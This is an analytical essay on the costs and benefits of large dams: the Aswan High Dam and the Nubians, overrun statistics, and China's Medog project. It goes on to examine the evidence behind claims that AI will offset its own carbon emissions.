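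Archaeologists saved more of what they valued than the villagers did. UNESCO led a campaign that moved more than 20 monuments, including the temples of Abu Simbel, which engineers cut into blocks and rebuilt on higher ground. Polish excavators saved more than 100 medieval wall paintings from a buried cathedral at Faras in Sudan. But mud-brick buildings were impossible to move, and the lake covered the ancient fortress of Buhen and many sites that nobody had fully excavated. In *غرق الآثار النوبية السودانية في بحيرة السد العالي وأثرها في أسرار التاريخ*, محمد (2026) mourns the drowned sites on the Sudanese side, which are much less famous than Abu Simbel.

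The dam also traps nearly all of the Nile's sediment, more than 100 million tons a year, which used to replenish the delta's coast. At the Rosetta mouth, the shore retreated by about 100 meters a year in the 1970s and 1980s, until sea walls slowed the loss. The coast had started to erode around 1900, when older dams and barrages were already holding back some of the silt, but the High Dam made the erosion much worse. Sea walls can protect a stretch of coast, but they don't bring back the sediment, and the delta is sinking as the sea rises.

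### Harms that stayed small or faded

Critics of the dam also made forecasts, and many were wrong. *Egypt's High Aswan Dam* (Richardson and Clyma, 1979) judged the project a success for the Egyptian people and complained that adverse reports continued. *Aswan dam revisited* (Biswas, 2002) described it as "the most vilified dam in the world". Richardson and Clyma were working on an Egyptian water project, so they were not entirely impartial, but later evidence supports them on several points.

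Some engineers feared that the lake would never fill because water would seep away through porous rock, but it was nearly full by the mid-1970s. Others predicted that the river, now free of silt, would cut several meters into its bed and undermine bridges and barrages. The bed mostly dropped by less than one meter. The loss of silt also mattered less than expected. Only about a tenth of it had settled on fields, and it contained little usable nitrogen, so farmers replaced it with fertilizer, at some cost.

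The dam severely damaged the fisheries at first. It stopped the autumn flood that had carried nutrients into the Mediterranean, and the sardine catch off the delta fell from about 18,000 tons in 1962 to a few hundred by the end of the decade. Catches recovered from the 1980s on, mainly because fertilizer runoff and sewage supplied new nutrients. Lake Nasser also became a fishery, whose catch peaked at about 34,000 tons in 1981. This offset the loss for the country as a whole, but the sardine fishermen who had lost their income were not the people fishing the lake.

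Planners had clear warning that the dam could spread disease. Schistosomiasis, an infection that causes lasting damage to the bladder or liver, comes from a parasite that lives in water snails, and the snails thrive in canals that never dry out. In the 1930s, researchers saw infection rates multiply in Upper Egyptian villages within a few years of the switch to year-round irrigation. The High Dam extended that kind of irrigation to many more villages, which increased the danger. Infection still became much rarer across Egypt over the following decades, as public health programs, drugs and safer water supplies removed most of the danger.

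Year-round irrigation also raised the water table and left salt in the soil. In response, Egypt began one of the world's largest underground drainage programs in 1970, funded partly by World Bank loans. The drains worked, but their cost should be counted as part of the cost of the dam.

### The Nubians' claim to return

The old villages are under water, so Nubians now claim the right to settle on the shores of the lake. The 2014 constitution recognized a right of return for the first time, according to the *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples*. Article 236 gave the state ten years to carry it out.

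The deadline passed in 2024. A writer for Al Manassa says that the government has done nothing to meet the obligation, and that presidential decrees closed the land to settlement by designating it as restricted military zones. In *Dashing Nubians' Hopes of Returning Home*, Mahmoud (2018) had already interpreted a new development law for Upper Egypt as a sign that the government was abandoning its duty. The authorities also prosecuted people who demanded to return. In a statement titled *Egypt*, the Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies (CIHRS) and other groups called for the release of 32 activists who had made the demand peacefully and faced up to five years in prison.

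Not all Nubians want to go back. *The Political Culture of Young Nubians in Egypt* describes disagreement and considerable apprehension about returning. It attributes the revived claim to return partly to worsening economic conditions and partly to the government's decision to settle other Egyptians in Old Nubia. In September 2026, Egypt Window's *تعثر تصاريح الزراعة في بحيرة ناصر يعيد إحياء مطالب النوبيين بالعودة* reported that trouble getting permits to farm beside the lake had renewed calls for return.

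The government has made more progress on compensation. In September 2026 it published two decrees for people who had never been compensated for either Aswan dam. They or their heirs will get free land or housing, or a share of about 36 million pounds in cash, according to Vetogate's *بالأسماء، رئيس الوزراء يقرر صرف التعويضات النقدية لباقي متضرري خزان أسوان* (2026). المسن's *محافظ أسوان يتابع مستجدات ملف تعويضات أهالى النوبة* (2026) reports that officials were still working through the remaining payments and land transfers in late October. Some Nubians distrust this approach. In Middle East Online's *Egypt's Nubians hold on to 'right of return'*, the activist Hani Youssef said of an earlier round of compensation that the government "just wants the Nubians to drop their right to return".

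### What a kept promise justifies

Economists often approve a project if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. The High Dam seems to pass this test easily. In 1997 Egypt's GDP was roughly 4,000 pounds per person. Paying that much to each of the 100,000 displaced people would have cost 400 million pounds a year, less than 6% of the lower estimate of the dam's annual benefit. If they and their descendants had numbered 300,000 by then, paying them all would have cost about 17%.

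The dam's large benefits justified building it but were a poor excuse for treating the Nubians badly, because Egypt could have afforded to treat them well. In the Aral basin, the government could at least have argued that there was little surplus to share. Egypt's government was too poor in 1964 to pay everything at once, but it could have tied payments to the dam's earnings. The cash in the 2026 decrees is about half a percent of the dam's benefit in 1997, and prices have risen more than tenfold since then. The decrees cover only people whom earlier schemes missed, but some of them waited more than 60 years.

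Money can't replace everything the Nubians lost, and a second crop in the delta doesn't help a family whose village and cemetery are under the lake. The Nubians also had no real power to refuse. If someone thinks it is wrong to impose such a loss on people without their consent, the dam's success is no reason to change their mind.

The government can no longer return the villages, but it can still open more of the lakeshore to Nubian settlement. It may have reasons to limit settlement there, such as border security or keeping farm chemicals out of the country's main water supply. But it needs to justify those limits separately from the dam's benefits, because the dam would store just as much water with Nubians living beside the lake.

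## How large dams have performed as a group

The Aswan High Dam repaid its cost several times over, but a government considering a new dam can't assume its own will do as well. It needs to look at how other dams have performed, and the largest sample for this comes from Ansar and colleagues. The sample covers 245 large dams in 65 countries, dating from 1934 to 2007, which cost a total of $353 billion at 2010 prices. About three-quarters of them generate electricity, and the rest supply water or control floods. Engineers call a dam large if its wall is more than 15 meters high, and the world has about 45,000 of these.

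### Budgets and schedules

The study measured overruns in both cost, after removing inflation, and construction time:

| | Cost | Construction time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dams that exceeded the estimate | 3 in 4 | 8 in 10 |
| Average overrun | 96% | 44% (2.3 years) |
| Median overrun | 27% | 27% (1.7 years) |
| Allowance needed for an 80% chance of staying within the estimate | 99% | 66% |

Forecasts did not improve over the seven decades. Each extra year of planned construction added 5 to 6 percentage points to the expected cost overrun. North American dams exceeded their budgets by 11% on average, compared with 104% elsewhere, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for factors such as project size. North American firms had advised on three-quarters of the dams, and Ansar and colleagues suspect that these advisers based their estimates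 too closely on experience at home.

The last row of the table shows a forecast for a new dam based on the record of past ones. Pakistan planned to open its Diamer-Bhasha dam in 2021, ten years after work was due to start. Ansar and colleagues predicted 2027 or 2028. They also thought that, on a realistic budget, its costs would exceed its benefits. Pakistan did not sign the main construction contract until 2020, so even their predicted opening date now looks too early.

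### Why the average is so much higher than the median

A dam can't come in far below its budget, but its overrun has no upper limit. One dam in five in the study cost more than twice its budget, and one in ten cost more than three times its budget. Builders often discover the worst problems only after they have started, when stopping would mean losing everything they have spent. At Itumbiara in Brazil, planners knew that the rock was weak and set aside 20% of the base cost to deal with it, but it cost 96%. The planners of Colombia's Chivor dam made no allowance in their budget for a fall in the peso. When the peso fell, this alone raised the cost by 32%, because more than half of the spending was on imports.

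A few such cases can raise the average overrun far above the median. In an invented set of ten dams, each has a budget of $100 million, and the final costs, in millions, are 90, 95, 105, 115, 125, 130, 145, 170, 230 and 755. The median overrun is about 27% and the average is 96%, as in the real data. The last dam accounts for two-thirds of the total overrun.

Whether large dams look worthwhile depends heavily on whether one uses the median cost overrun (27%) or the average (96%). Planners of the dams in the study typically forecast a benefit-cost ratio of 1.4. The median overrun lowers that ratio to 1.4 / 1.27 = 1.10, so the dam is still worth building. The average overrun lowers it to 1.4 / 1.96 = 0.71, a heavy loss.

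The median describes a typical dam, while the average matters to someone who pays for many of them. If each dam in the invented set brings $140 million in benefits, six of the ten are worth building, but all ten together cost $1,960 million and bring only $1,400 million. A country that builds a single dam will probably get one of the six, but it also has a one-in-ten chance of a disaster whose cost it can't spread over other projects.

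These ratios assume that dams deliver their promised benefits. Ansar and colleagues had preliminary figures for 84 of the hydropower dams, whose benefits fell 11% short on average. With that shortfall, the ratio at the median overrun drops to 0.98, so the typical dam's benefits are slightly less than its costs.

### The critics

The study angered many dam engineers, partly because, when Ansar and colleagues announced the results, Flyvbjerg divided the people who forecast megaprojects into "fools" and "liars".

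Critics asked to see the data. Ansar told the construction magazine ENR that his team couldn't share the database because they were still using it for other case studies. That is a poor reason to withhold the evidence for such a strong claim about public spending. Publishing the data would also clear up inconsistencies in the average overrun, which is 96% in the paper and 90% in the press release, while the paper's separate averages for North America and the rest of the world imply about 89%.

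One unnamed dam reportedly cost about 50 times its budget. In Water Power Magazine, the Brazilian engineer Roberto Bertol wrote that he was sure engineers could not be that wrong. An overrun of 5,000% on one dam adds about 20 percentage points to the average for 245 dams, so without it the average would be about 76%, still far above the median. The paper reports both the average and the median, and the average is the right one for judging a whole program of dams, though another engineer, Brian Sadden, called the emphasis on it an "abuse of statistics".

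Adama Nombre, then president of the International Commission on Large Dams, an industry body, objected that 245 dams could not represent 50,000. A random sample of 245 would be large enough, but Ansar and colleagues used every dam for which they could find reliable records, mostly from development banks and US government agencies. Nobody knows whether dams without good records did better or worse. Ansar suspects they did worse, and told ENR that some people seemed to be "working very hard to erase their footsteps".

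Other researchers have found smaller cost overruns. Julian Kirchherr, who studied water projects at Oxford, pointed ENR to the World Commission on Dams' average of 56% for 81 dams and to two studies of World Bank dams that both found 27%. Ansar replied that his median was also 27%, but the World Bank figures are averages, so the match is a coincidence. The dams in Ansar's study cost roughly twice their combined budgets, while those in the more recent World Bank study cost about 28% more than theirs. The World Bank may have chosen or supervised its projects better, and its budgets already included an allowance for unexpected work. The rest of the gap is hard to explain without the data.

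Kirchherr's more important objection was that nobody can judge a dam from its costs alone. He cited Itaipu, on the border of Brazil and Paraguay, which supplied 78% of Paraguay's electricity. Ansar and colleagues describe the same dam as a failure because it cost 240% more than planned, and they doubt it will ever repay its cost.

### Counting the benefits as well

In *Were the Hydro Dams Financed by the World Bank from 1976 to 2005 Worthwhile?*, Awojobi and Jenkins (2015) estimated the costs and benefits of 58 hydropower dams. They valued each dam's electricity at the cost of building and running oil-fired plants to produce the same amount. The forecast benefit-cost ratio for the group was about 2. After cost overruns, it was about 1.5, and the annual return had fallen from 20% to 14%.

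The estimated total net benefit of $505 billion is not comparable with the construction costs of about $60 billion, because it includes interest at 10% a year up to 2014. At that rate, a dollar gained in 1984 counts as more than $17. The ratio of 1.5 is a better guide to how well the dams did.

Twenty-eight of the 58 dams cost more than they were worth, including all 17 with a capacity below 100 megawatts. The seven largest produced about 70% of the net benefit. A few extreme cases therefore dominate this average too, but here they are successes. These results also count against the advice in Ansar's press release that many smaller projects are generally better than one huge dam, at least if the smaller projects are also dams.

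Ansar and colleagues cite the Itumbiara dam as an example of how badly planners can misjudge ground conditions. Awojobi and Jenkins agree that the dam cost almost twice its budget, but they estimate its benefits at four times the budget, so it was still a good investment.

However, Awojobi and Jenkins assumed, without testing it, that each dam would produce the electricity its planners had forecast, adjusted only for late completion. An 11% shortfall, like the one in Ansar's preliminary figures, would leave the overall ratio at about 1.3. The choice of oil as the alternative matters more. If coal, gas or another source could have supplied the same power for a third less, the ratio would fall to about 1 and the net gain would disappear. On the other hand, the estimate excludes the benefits of irrigation, flood control and lower carbon emissions. In a follow-up covering 68 dams, Baurzhan and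 Jenkins found that environmental benefits raised the return from 15.4% to 17.3%. The 2015 study also omitted environmental damage and any losses to displaced people beyond the resettlement budget, which it counted as a cost.

Together, the two studies suggest how large a margin of forecast benefits over costs planners should require, though they don't settle whether the world should build more dams. By Ansar's figures, a dam needs a forecast benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2 to have an 80% chance that its benefits will cover its costs. If benefits also fall 11% short, it needs a ratio of about 2.2. The typical forecast of 1.4 is well below that, while the best World Bank projects were far above it.

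### The World Commission on Dams

Years of protest against projects such as the Sardar Sarovar dam, on the Narmada River in western India, led the World Bank and the conservation organization IUCN to set up the World Commission on Dams in 1998. Its members included both the head of the engineering company ABB and Medha Patkar, a leader of the movement against Sardar Sarovar. Their report, *Dams and Development* (2000), estimated that large dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. The range is wide because governments often kept poor records. The estimate also leaves out many people who lost land to canals or who lived downstream and saw their fisheries decline.

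Planners tended to underestimate how many people would be displaced, as well as the cost. The commission cited a World Bank review of projects of all kinds that displaced people, which found that 47% more people had to move than was estimated at approval. Planners can increase a construction budget after work begins, but families left out of the original count may receive nothing.

The commission found that performance depended on what a dam was for. Irrigation dams typically watered less land than planned, failed to recover their costs and were less profitable than expected. Hydropower dams came closer to their targets. More than half of those in the commission's survey produced less power than planned, but a few produced much more, which raised the average. The 20% shortfall in their first year therefore seems to have been largely temporary. At Aswan in Egypt, too, the electricity came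 closer to what was promised than the new farmland did.

The commission also credited dams with large benefits, including 12% to 16% of the world's food production. Many engineers and several governments still rejected its report as biased against dams. Deliberate bias is less likely because the commissioners came from opposing sides and signed the same report, although Patkar added a comment that it did not go far enough.

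### Who gained and who lost in India

These averages don't show whether people near a dam ended up poorer than they would have been without it. Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande tried to find out in *Dams* (2007), using records from Indian districts between the early 1970s and 1999. India had built more than 4,000 large dams, mostly for irrigation.

A simple comparison of districts with and without dams would mislead, because governments choose where to build. If they favor districts with promising farmland, those districts may grow faster even if the dams do nothing. Duflo and Pande needed a factor that gave some districts more dams but was unrelated to the districts' prospects, and they used river slope. Irrigation dams work best on rivers with a moderate gradient, which lets water run from the reservoir into canals. Very steep rivers suit hydropower better.

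For each district and year, Duflo and Pande predicted the number of dams from the gradients of the district's rivers, the national pace of dam building that year and the state's share of India's dams in 1970. They then checked whether farm output and poverty changed more in districts where they had predicted more new dams than in other districts in the same state. Because they compared changes over time, permanent differences between hilly and flat districts could not produce the result. The method could still give a wrong answer if moderately sloping districts had changed for some other reason just as dam building sped up. Duflo and Pande reduced this risk by allowing for other geographical features, such as elevation, but they could not rule it out.

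In India, districts downstream of a new dam irrigated more land, grew more crops and suffered less when the rains failed. The district containing the dam grew no more than before, and poverty there increased. Its people had lost land to the reservoir, and some of the remaining soil became waterlogged or salty, while most of the water went to farms downstream. Poverty fell too little downstream to make up for the increase near the dams, so dams increased poverty overall.

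Duflo and Pande calculated that the dams were marginally cost-effective, even though they made poverty worse. The rise in poverty shows that any compensation paid was not enough. The gains were so close to the cost that full compensation would have left little surplus, unlike at Aswan.

### China's Medog project

In July 2025 China started building the world's largest hydropower project at Medog in Tibet, on the Yarlung Tsangpo, which becomes the Brahmaputra in India. It will have a capacity of 60 gigawatts and produce about 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times as much as the Three Gorges Dam, according to *Global hydropower outlook report puts China at the head of the pack* (Xia, 2026). It is expected to cost 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $170 billion. *Nepal devastation puts China's giant dam under scrutiny* (Bishnu J, 2026) describes a plan for five dams, with completion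 around 2033.

Applying the record of Ansar's 245 dams to these estimates gives:

| | Current estimate | Even chance of doing better | 80% chance of doing better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 1.2 trillion yuan | 1.5 trillion yuan | 2.4 trillion yuan |
| Completion | 2033 | 2035 | 2038 |

A different comparison group gives a more favorable forecast for Medog. The 22 Asian dams that Awojobi and Jenkins studied exceeded their budgets by less than 8% on average, and a similar overrun would bring Medog's cost to about 1.3 trillion yuan. The eight dams in China returned 22.7% a year, against a forecast of 24%. Chinese builders have more experience with giant dams than anyone else, so their record deserves considerable weight.

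But eight dams are a small group, and none was much like Medog. The project will use a drop of about 2,000 meters along a gorge near the boundary of two tectonic plates. Chinese engineering journals have described how hard it is to tunnel through the permafrost and loose sediment there, and bad ground caused some of the worst overruns elsewhere. Malcolm Turnbull, president of the International Hydropower Association, told Xia that Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, "does not apply to digging holes". Before committing to all five dams, China should at least have checked that the project would still be worthwhile at 2.4 trillion yuan.

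Even that cost would not threaten China's finances. The current estimate is less than 1% of the country's annual output, while the budget for Diamer-Bhasha was about 9% of Pakistan's. Ansar told ENR that big dams are viable mainly in big economies.

The benefits could also be very large. At Kharecha and Hansen's rate of 29 deaths per terawatt-hour, replacing coal power with Medog's electricity would prevent about 8,700 deaths a year from air pollution, as well as a great deal of carbon dioxide emissions. The rate is only a rough guide, and the benefit would be smaller if wind and solar power would have replaced some of that coal by the mid-2030s anyway, as they might.

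People near the site have already begun to suffer losses. In November 2026 EarthSense Labs, an Indian company that analyzes satellite images, reported that entire villages had disappeared from the main dam site. Tibetan Review's *Entire villages cleared, river diverted as China builds world’s largest dam* (2026) describes the construction as advanced and widespread. The headline slightly overstates the evidence, because the images show diversion works but don't establish that the whole river has changed course. Assam Times' *Satellite analysis points to diversion works at China’s Medog hydropower site* (2026) places these works at Mainling. China could have learned from the first of the five dams before clearing land for the rest, but it has less chance to do so if work goes ahead at every site at once.

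Medog may also cause losses outside China that its budget doesn't cover. Indian officials fear sudden floods and changes in the river's flow. An earthquake could also send landslides into the gorge and cause flooding downstream, even if every dam survived. *Satellite imagery shows villages removed, roads built at Chinese dam site* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that India is planning an 11.2-gigawatt dam on the same river, partly to offset Medog's effects. Protests against that dam turned violent in the town of Pasighat in October 2026 (Dai, *Protests against Siang mega-dam in Arunachal Pradesh turn violent*, 2026). The protesters fear that the dam will displace them, so people on both sides of the border could lose their land because of Medog.

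## The claim that AI will repay its own emissions

Some technology executives promise that AI will solve climate change and eventually prevent more emissions than it causes. Meanwhile, power companies are burning more gas and coal to supply the data centers that run AI. The executives rarely say how much AI will cut emissions or by when, whereas the backers of a dam normally say how much electricity it will produce and when.

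At a conference in 2024, someone asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy without missing its climate targets. He replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway". According to TechSpot, he then said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". The same year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in his essay *The Intelligence Age* that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace.

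Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, has changed his version of this claim. *Nvidia chief disputes climate consequences of AI* (Hiar, 2024) reports that he told policymakers AI would do things "with a lot less energy" and that wind and solar could power data centers. In September 2026 he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that within four or five years the world would undoubtedly use "a lot more fossil fuel", but he still advised anyone who wanted a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) points out that he was vague about the remedy, which might be solar, nuclear, hydropower or something else. Others have been more specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has wondered whether AI might find the "perfect battery", and the investor Reid Hoffman hopes it will help people build fusion plants.

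Schmidt's prediction that climate targets will be missed does little to support his preference for betting on AI over constraining it. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people emit, so an extra ton does about as much harm after a missed target as before it. Governments also have other choices, such as allowing data centers but requiring them to run on clean power. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, adds that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. That doesn't make him wrong, but he would profit from the bet even if AI never offset its own emissions.

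### What data centers emit, and AI's share

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Their use then rose steeply, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the agency's latest outlook, and Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, puts the 2030 total at about 1,000 terawatt-hours. If that is double current use, data centers now use about 500 terawatt-hours.

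Emissions would rise less than electricity use because the IEA expects each unit of electricity to produce about 15% less carbon dioxide. The agency estimated emissions in 2024 at 180 million tons of carbon dioxide. A 70% increase would bring the total to about 300 million tons, less than 1% of the roughly 38 billion tons the world emits from energy each year.

Much of this has nothing to do with AI, since data centers also store files, stream video and run ordinary websites. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, collects the estimates of AI's share:

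| | All data centers | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity in 2024 | About 415 terawatt-hours | Roughly 15% of that, by the IEA's very uncertain estimate |
| Carbon dioxide | 180 million tons in 2024 | 33 to 80 million tons in 2025, by the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao's estimate |
| Growth to 2030 | About double | Half of the growth or more |

Estimates of AI's emissions vary widely because companies don't publish the figures. Google has calculated the energy used by a single chatbot query, so it could presumably estimate its total. That would be an easy way to learn about the loss without building anything.

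Official forecasts of AI's emissions have sometimes been far too low. The British government had concluded that emissions from new data centers would be negligible. In March 2026, *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* (Gabbatiss, 2026) disputed this, and within two months officials had raised their estimate more than a hundredfold. *Officials hugely underestimated impact of AI datacentres on UK carbon emissions* (Gayle, 2026) gives the new upper estimate as 123 million tons over ten years.

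Companies are also missing their own targets. Google aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but by 2024 they had risen by more than 50%, according to Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). To meet its target, Google would have to cut them by two-thirds between 2024 and 2030.

### Gas plants that nobody has built yet

Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, cites a count by the research group Global Energy Monitor of 189 gigawatts of gas capacity in development for US data centers. Bloomberg calculated that 99 proposed plants, with a combined capacity of 126 gigawatts, would emit 318 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about a fifth of the US power industry's current emissions. Nelder scales this up to 447 million tons for the full 189 gigawatts, though scaling in proportion to capacity gives 477 million. He also cites an estimate of 662 million.

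Most of these plants are still only proposals, and developers often propose the same data center in several places to see who offers the best terms. The totals also look unrealistically large. Bloomberg's figures imply that the 99 plants would generate about 700 terawatt-hours a year, which is more than all the world's data centers use today and more than the IEA expects their use to grow by 2030. Either the IEA's forecast is much too low, or developers will cancel many of the plants or leave them idle much of the time.

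American utilities made a similar mistake when they ordered reactors for demand that never came. A closer precedent dates from around 2000, when the coal industry predicted that computers would soon need half of the country's electricity. McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who says that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants as a result.

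Even if developers build only a third of the 126 gigawatts, the plants would emit about 100 million tons a year, and gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more. Many will be on data center sites, where Nelder says utility regulators generally have no authority. People living nearby will breathe the exhaust, and the climate damage will affect people all over the world, most of whom had no say in it.

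### Using AI to find more oil

AI can also raise emissions through its uses. Oil companies use it to find deposits and get more out of the ground, and a 2026 paper in *npj Climate Action* modeled the effect. Its authors include Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees who now campaign on the issue, and Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University. The paper compared the extra emissions when AI makes fossil fuel production more efficient with the emissions avoided when it does the same for renewable energy. Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables* reports that the extra emissions were larger than the avoided ones and far exceeded those from powering data centers.

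Part of the reason is that fossil fuels still supply much more of the world's energy than renewables, so the same percentage improvement makes a bigger difference for fossil fuels. In Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted*, Alpine concludes that speeding up renewables can't produce a net benefit without limits on the fossil fuel gains.

The result depends on how much AI improves each industry, which nobody has measured well. The comparison covers only energy production, so it doesn't test whether AI could save more by cutting waste in factories, buildings and transport. Reason's *AI isn't just extracting more fossil fuels—it's unlocking renewable energy too* (2026) offers a geothermal project in New Mexico as a counterexample, but one project is weak evidence of AI's net effect on emissions. The paper does show that comparing AI's savings only with data center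 emissions leaves out a potentially larger source of emissions.

### The estimates of what AI could save

For years the most widely repeated estimate was that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Google and the consulting firm BCG promoted it together, and their executives Brandt and Lesser (2023) wrote that policies supporting the use of AI for this purpose could be among the most impactful climate actions available. Joshi traced the number to a 2021 blog post in which BCG extrapolated it from its experience with clients. Google still used it in an April 2025 policy paper for the European Union.

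Two estimates from 2025 are more careful. One is from the IEA's report *Energy and AI*, which includes the chapter *AI and climate change*. The other is from *Green and intelligent*, by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues, in *npj Climate Action*.

| | IEA | Stern and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses counted | Existing tools in energy supply, industry, transport and buildings | Better use of wind and solar power, cheaper meat and dairy substitutes, cleaner and shared cars |
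| Adoption | Widespread, assuming that governments and companies remove the barriers | AI helps low-carbon products spread faster |
| Baseline | Emissions under current policies | Business as usual |
| Saving in 2035 | 1.4 billion tons, about 5% of energy emissions | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons |
| Data center and AI emissions in 2035 | 0.3 to 0.5 billion tons | 0.4 to 1.6 billion tons |

Much of the difference comes from food, which the IEA did not count. Stern and colleagues expected food to save between 0.9 and 3 billion tons, depending on how many people switch from meat and dairy. AI may help a company develop a better burger substitute, but AI can't make people buy it, and if they eat the substitute in addition to meat, it saves little.

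The IEA's main assumption was widespread adoption, but it saw no momentum toward this and warned that without it the effect could be marginal even in 2035. It also did not subtract rebound effects, which occur when people respond to greater efficiency by using more. For example, self-driving cars might save fuel on each trip but draw passengers away from trains and buses.

One can use the IEA's own numbers to ask how much of the assumed adoption has to happen before the savings match data center emissions:

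| Data center emissions in 2035 | No rebound | A third of savings lost to rebound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million tons | 21% | 32% |
| 500 million tons | 36% | 54% |

The claim that AI could save more emissions than data centers produce is plausible. It could hold even if adoption is quite disappointing, as long as the extra oil and gas from AI stays small. But cutting energy emissions by 5% would fall far short of solving climate change, and these figures don't show that the savings depend on the data centers companies are now building.

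### Joshi's review of the evidence

That dependence is what Joshi, an Australian climate analyst, examined. In September and October 2025 he went through eight prominent sources and found 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. He recorded what type of AI each claim involved and the best evidence it cited:

| Evidence cited | Share of claims |
| --- | --- |
| Published academic work | 26% |
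| Company websites and reports | 29% |
| Media, nonprofits, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Some of the citations were very weak. The IEA claimed that AI could avoid up to half of the waste in construction materials, but its source was a cost-estimating company's website that offered no data. Google reported that its solar mapping tool would help partners cut emissions by 6 million tons, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. According to the footnotes, this was the total saving from every rooftop solar installation the tool had assisted. Most of those homeowners might have installed panels anyway. If only one installation in a hundred depended on the tool, it saved 60,000 tons. That is still 60 times the tool's emissions, so the tool was probably worth having, but Google's figure didn't account for installations that would have happened without it.

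Joshi also found that 150 of the 154 claims concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind or identify objects in satellite images. The other four involved consumer generative AI, which produces text and pictures for the public, and all came from a 2023 Microsoft document. Yet he cites Schneider Electric scenarios in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, a founder of the nonprofit Climate Change AI, also said that we can have helpful AI without energy-hungry AI.

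Five of the review's eight sources came from Microsoft or Google, and two were chapters of the same IEA report, so the percentages describe corporate publicity better than the research as a whole. A claim without a citation may still be true. Joshi did not test the models behind the global estimates, and he classed generative systems built for a narrow task, such as designing molecules, as traditional AI. He acknowledges support for the work from several campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth.

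His distinction may also matter less as general-purpose models get better at science. Even Jacobin's critical essay accepts that AI could bring astonishing breakthroughs well before mid-century. If a general-purpose model designed a much cheaper battery, the argument that helpful AI is separate from energy-intensive AI would not hold in that case. But supporters would then be relying on a future discovery, and they can't cite the IEA's estimate as evidence for one because the IEA deliberately left such discoveries out.

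A discovery would also have to reach the market. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* argues that people already know how to replace most fossil fuels, and that AI can't remove most of the remaining obstacles. That understates what a large fall in cost can do, as cheap solar panels have shown. But it is right about permits, power lines and the political influence of existing industries, which a better battery wouldn't fix by itself.

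### Replies from AI's supporters

Ted Nordhaus, founder of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors technological solutions to environmental problems, makes an argument that doesn't depend on AI discovering anything. In *Could AI Save the Planet?* (2026), he writes that fast growth in electricity demand has historically sped up the spread of clean technology. His examples are American nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s and the recent growth of solar, wind and batteries in China and India. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang similarly predicted that investment in new supply would lower energy prices, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Build-Out Will Eventually Lower Energy Costs* (2026).

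The nuclear example is mixed. Rising demand led utilities to order reactors, but they later canceled many of them, and US coal generation almost tripled between 1960 and 1980. *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains* (Welstead, 2026) describes research that found new renewable power has mostly met new demand and has not displaced fossil fuels. The same researchers noted that in the first nine months of 2025, clean electricity grew faster than demand for the first time. More demand from data centers makes that harder to repeat.

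Extra demand helps new technologies more than mature ones. Supplying all of the 500 terawatt-hours that data centers may add by 2030 with new solar power would take about 380 gigawatts of panels. The world already has nearly 3,000 gigawatts, and prices have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total, so the extra orders would make panels only about 4% cheaper. A few large orders could lower the cost of advanced geothermal plants far more, because so few exist. Nordhaus's argument therefore gives technology companies a good reason to buy power from new kinds of clean plants, but little reason to build gas plants.

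The Heatmap essay, also from September 2026, is by Andrew Beebe, an investor at the venture capital firm Obvious Ventures who has a financial interest in climate companies that use AI. He concedes that data centers' emissions are worse than their financial cost, even though four companies expect to spend $745 billion on them in 2026. One of his examples is a 17-week trial on 2,400 American Airlines flights across the Atlantic, in which Google tested a system for avoiding contrails, the heat-trapping ice clouds that form behind aircraft. A trial on real flights is much better evidence than a consultant's impression. However, predicting where contrails will form is a narrow forecasting task, so the example fits Joshi's argument at least as well as Beebe's.

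In *The Optimist's Case on AI and Climate*, Bertelsen (2026) admits that AI is too new for anyone to know its precise effect, but sees far more evidence for hope than for disaster. Wagner and Bauer (2026) think the outcome depends on policy. They argue that markets will use AI wherever it is most profitable, and that without the right incentives it could become another huge source of emissions.

### The carbon debt

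Even if AI eventually saves more than it emits, the order matters. Sterman and Turliuk (2026) point out that AI's emissions are rising now while the savings will take time, which creates what they call a carbon debt. In an invented example, AI adds 300 million tons a year, and its savings start at zero and grow steadily:

| Growth in savings | Yearly savings exceed yearly emissions after | Debt repaid after |
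| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 million tons a year, starting now | 2 years | 4 years |
| 35 million tons a year, starting now | 9 years | 17 years |
| 140 million tons a year, starting in 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |

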